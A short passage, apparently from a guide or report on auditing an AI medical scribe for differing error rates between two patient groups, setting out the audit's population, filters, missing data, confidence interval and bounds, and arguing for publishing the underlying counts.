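| Target population | All adults in groups A and B who live in the clinics' area, including those who made no visits this year |
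| Unit | People, with one randomly chosen visit from each |
| Filters | 80% of group A and 70% of group B agreed to recording; nobody counted the patients whom doctors chose not to ask |
| Missing groups | 5% of group A and 20% of group B made no visits; 150 of the 300 people invited from group B came |
| Variables | An error is a false or missing statement that two clinicians confirmed against the recording; patients stated their own group |
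| Uncertainty | Among people with visits, the gap is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 8.1 |
| Bounds | For the whole population, the gap is between 1 and 16 points, or between −1 and 18 after allowing for chance |

The last two rows give different information, so reporting only the confidence interval would make the audit look far more conclusive than it is. With 2,000 patients per group, the auditors can be confident that the scribe does worse for group B's patients, but not quite confident that it does worse for group B as a whole.

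Auditors should also publish the four counts behind each group's rates, though they may have to withhold any count small enough that it could identify someone. Morales-Forero and colleagues published enough rates for a reader to reconstruct these counts and find the difference in prevalence, but a reader can't do this with the ratios in the conversation audit.
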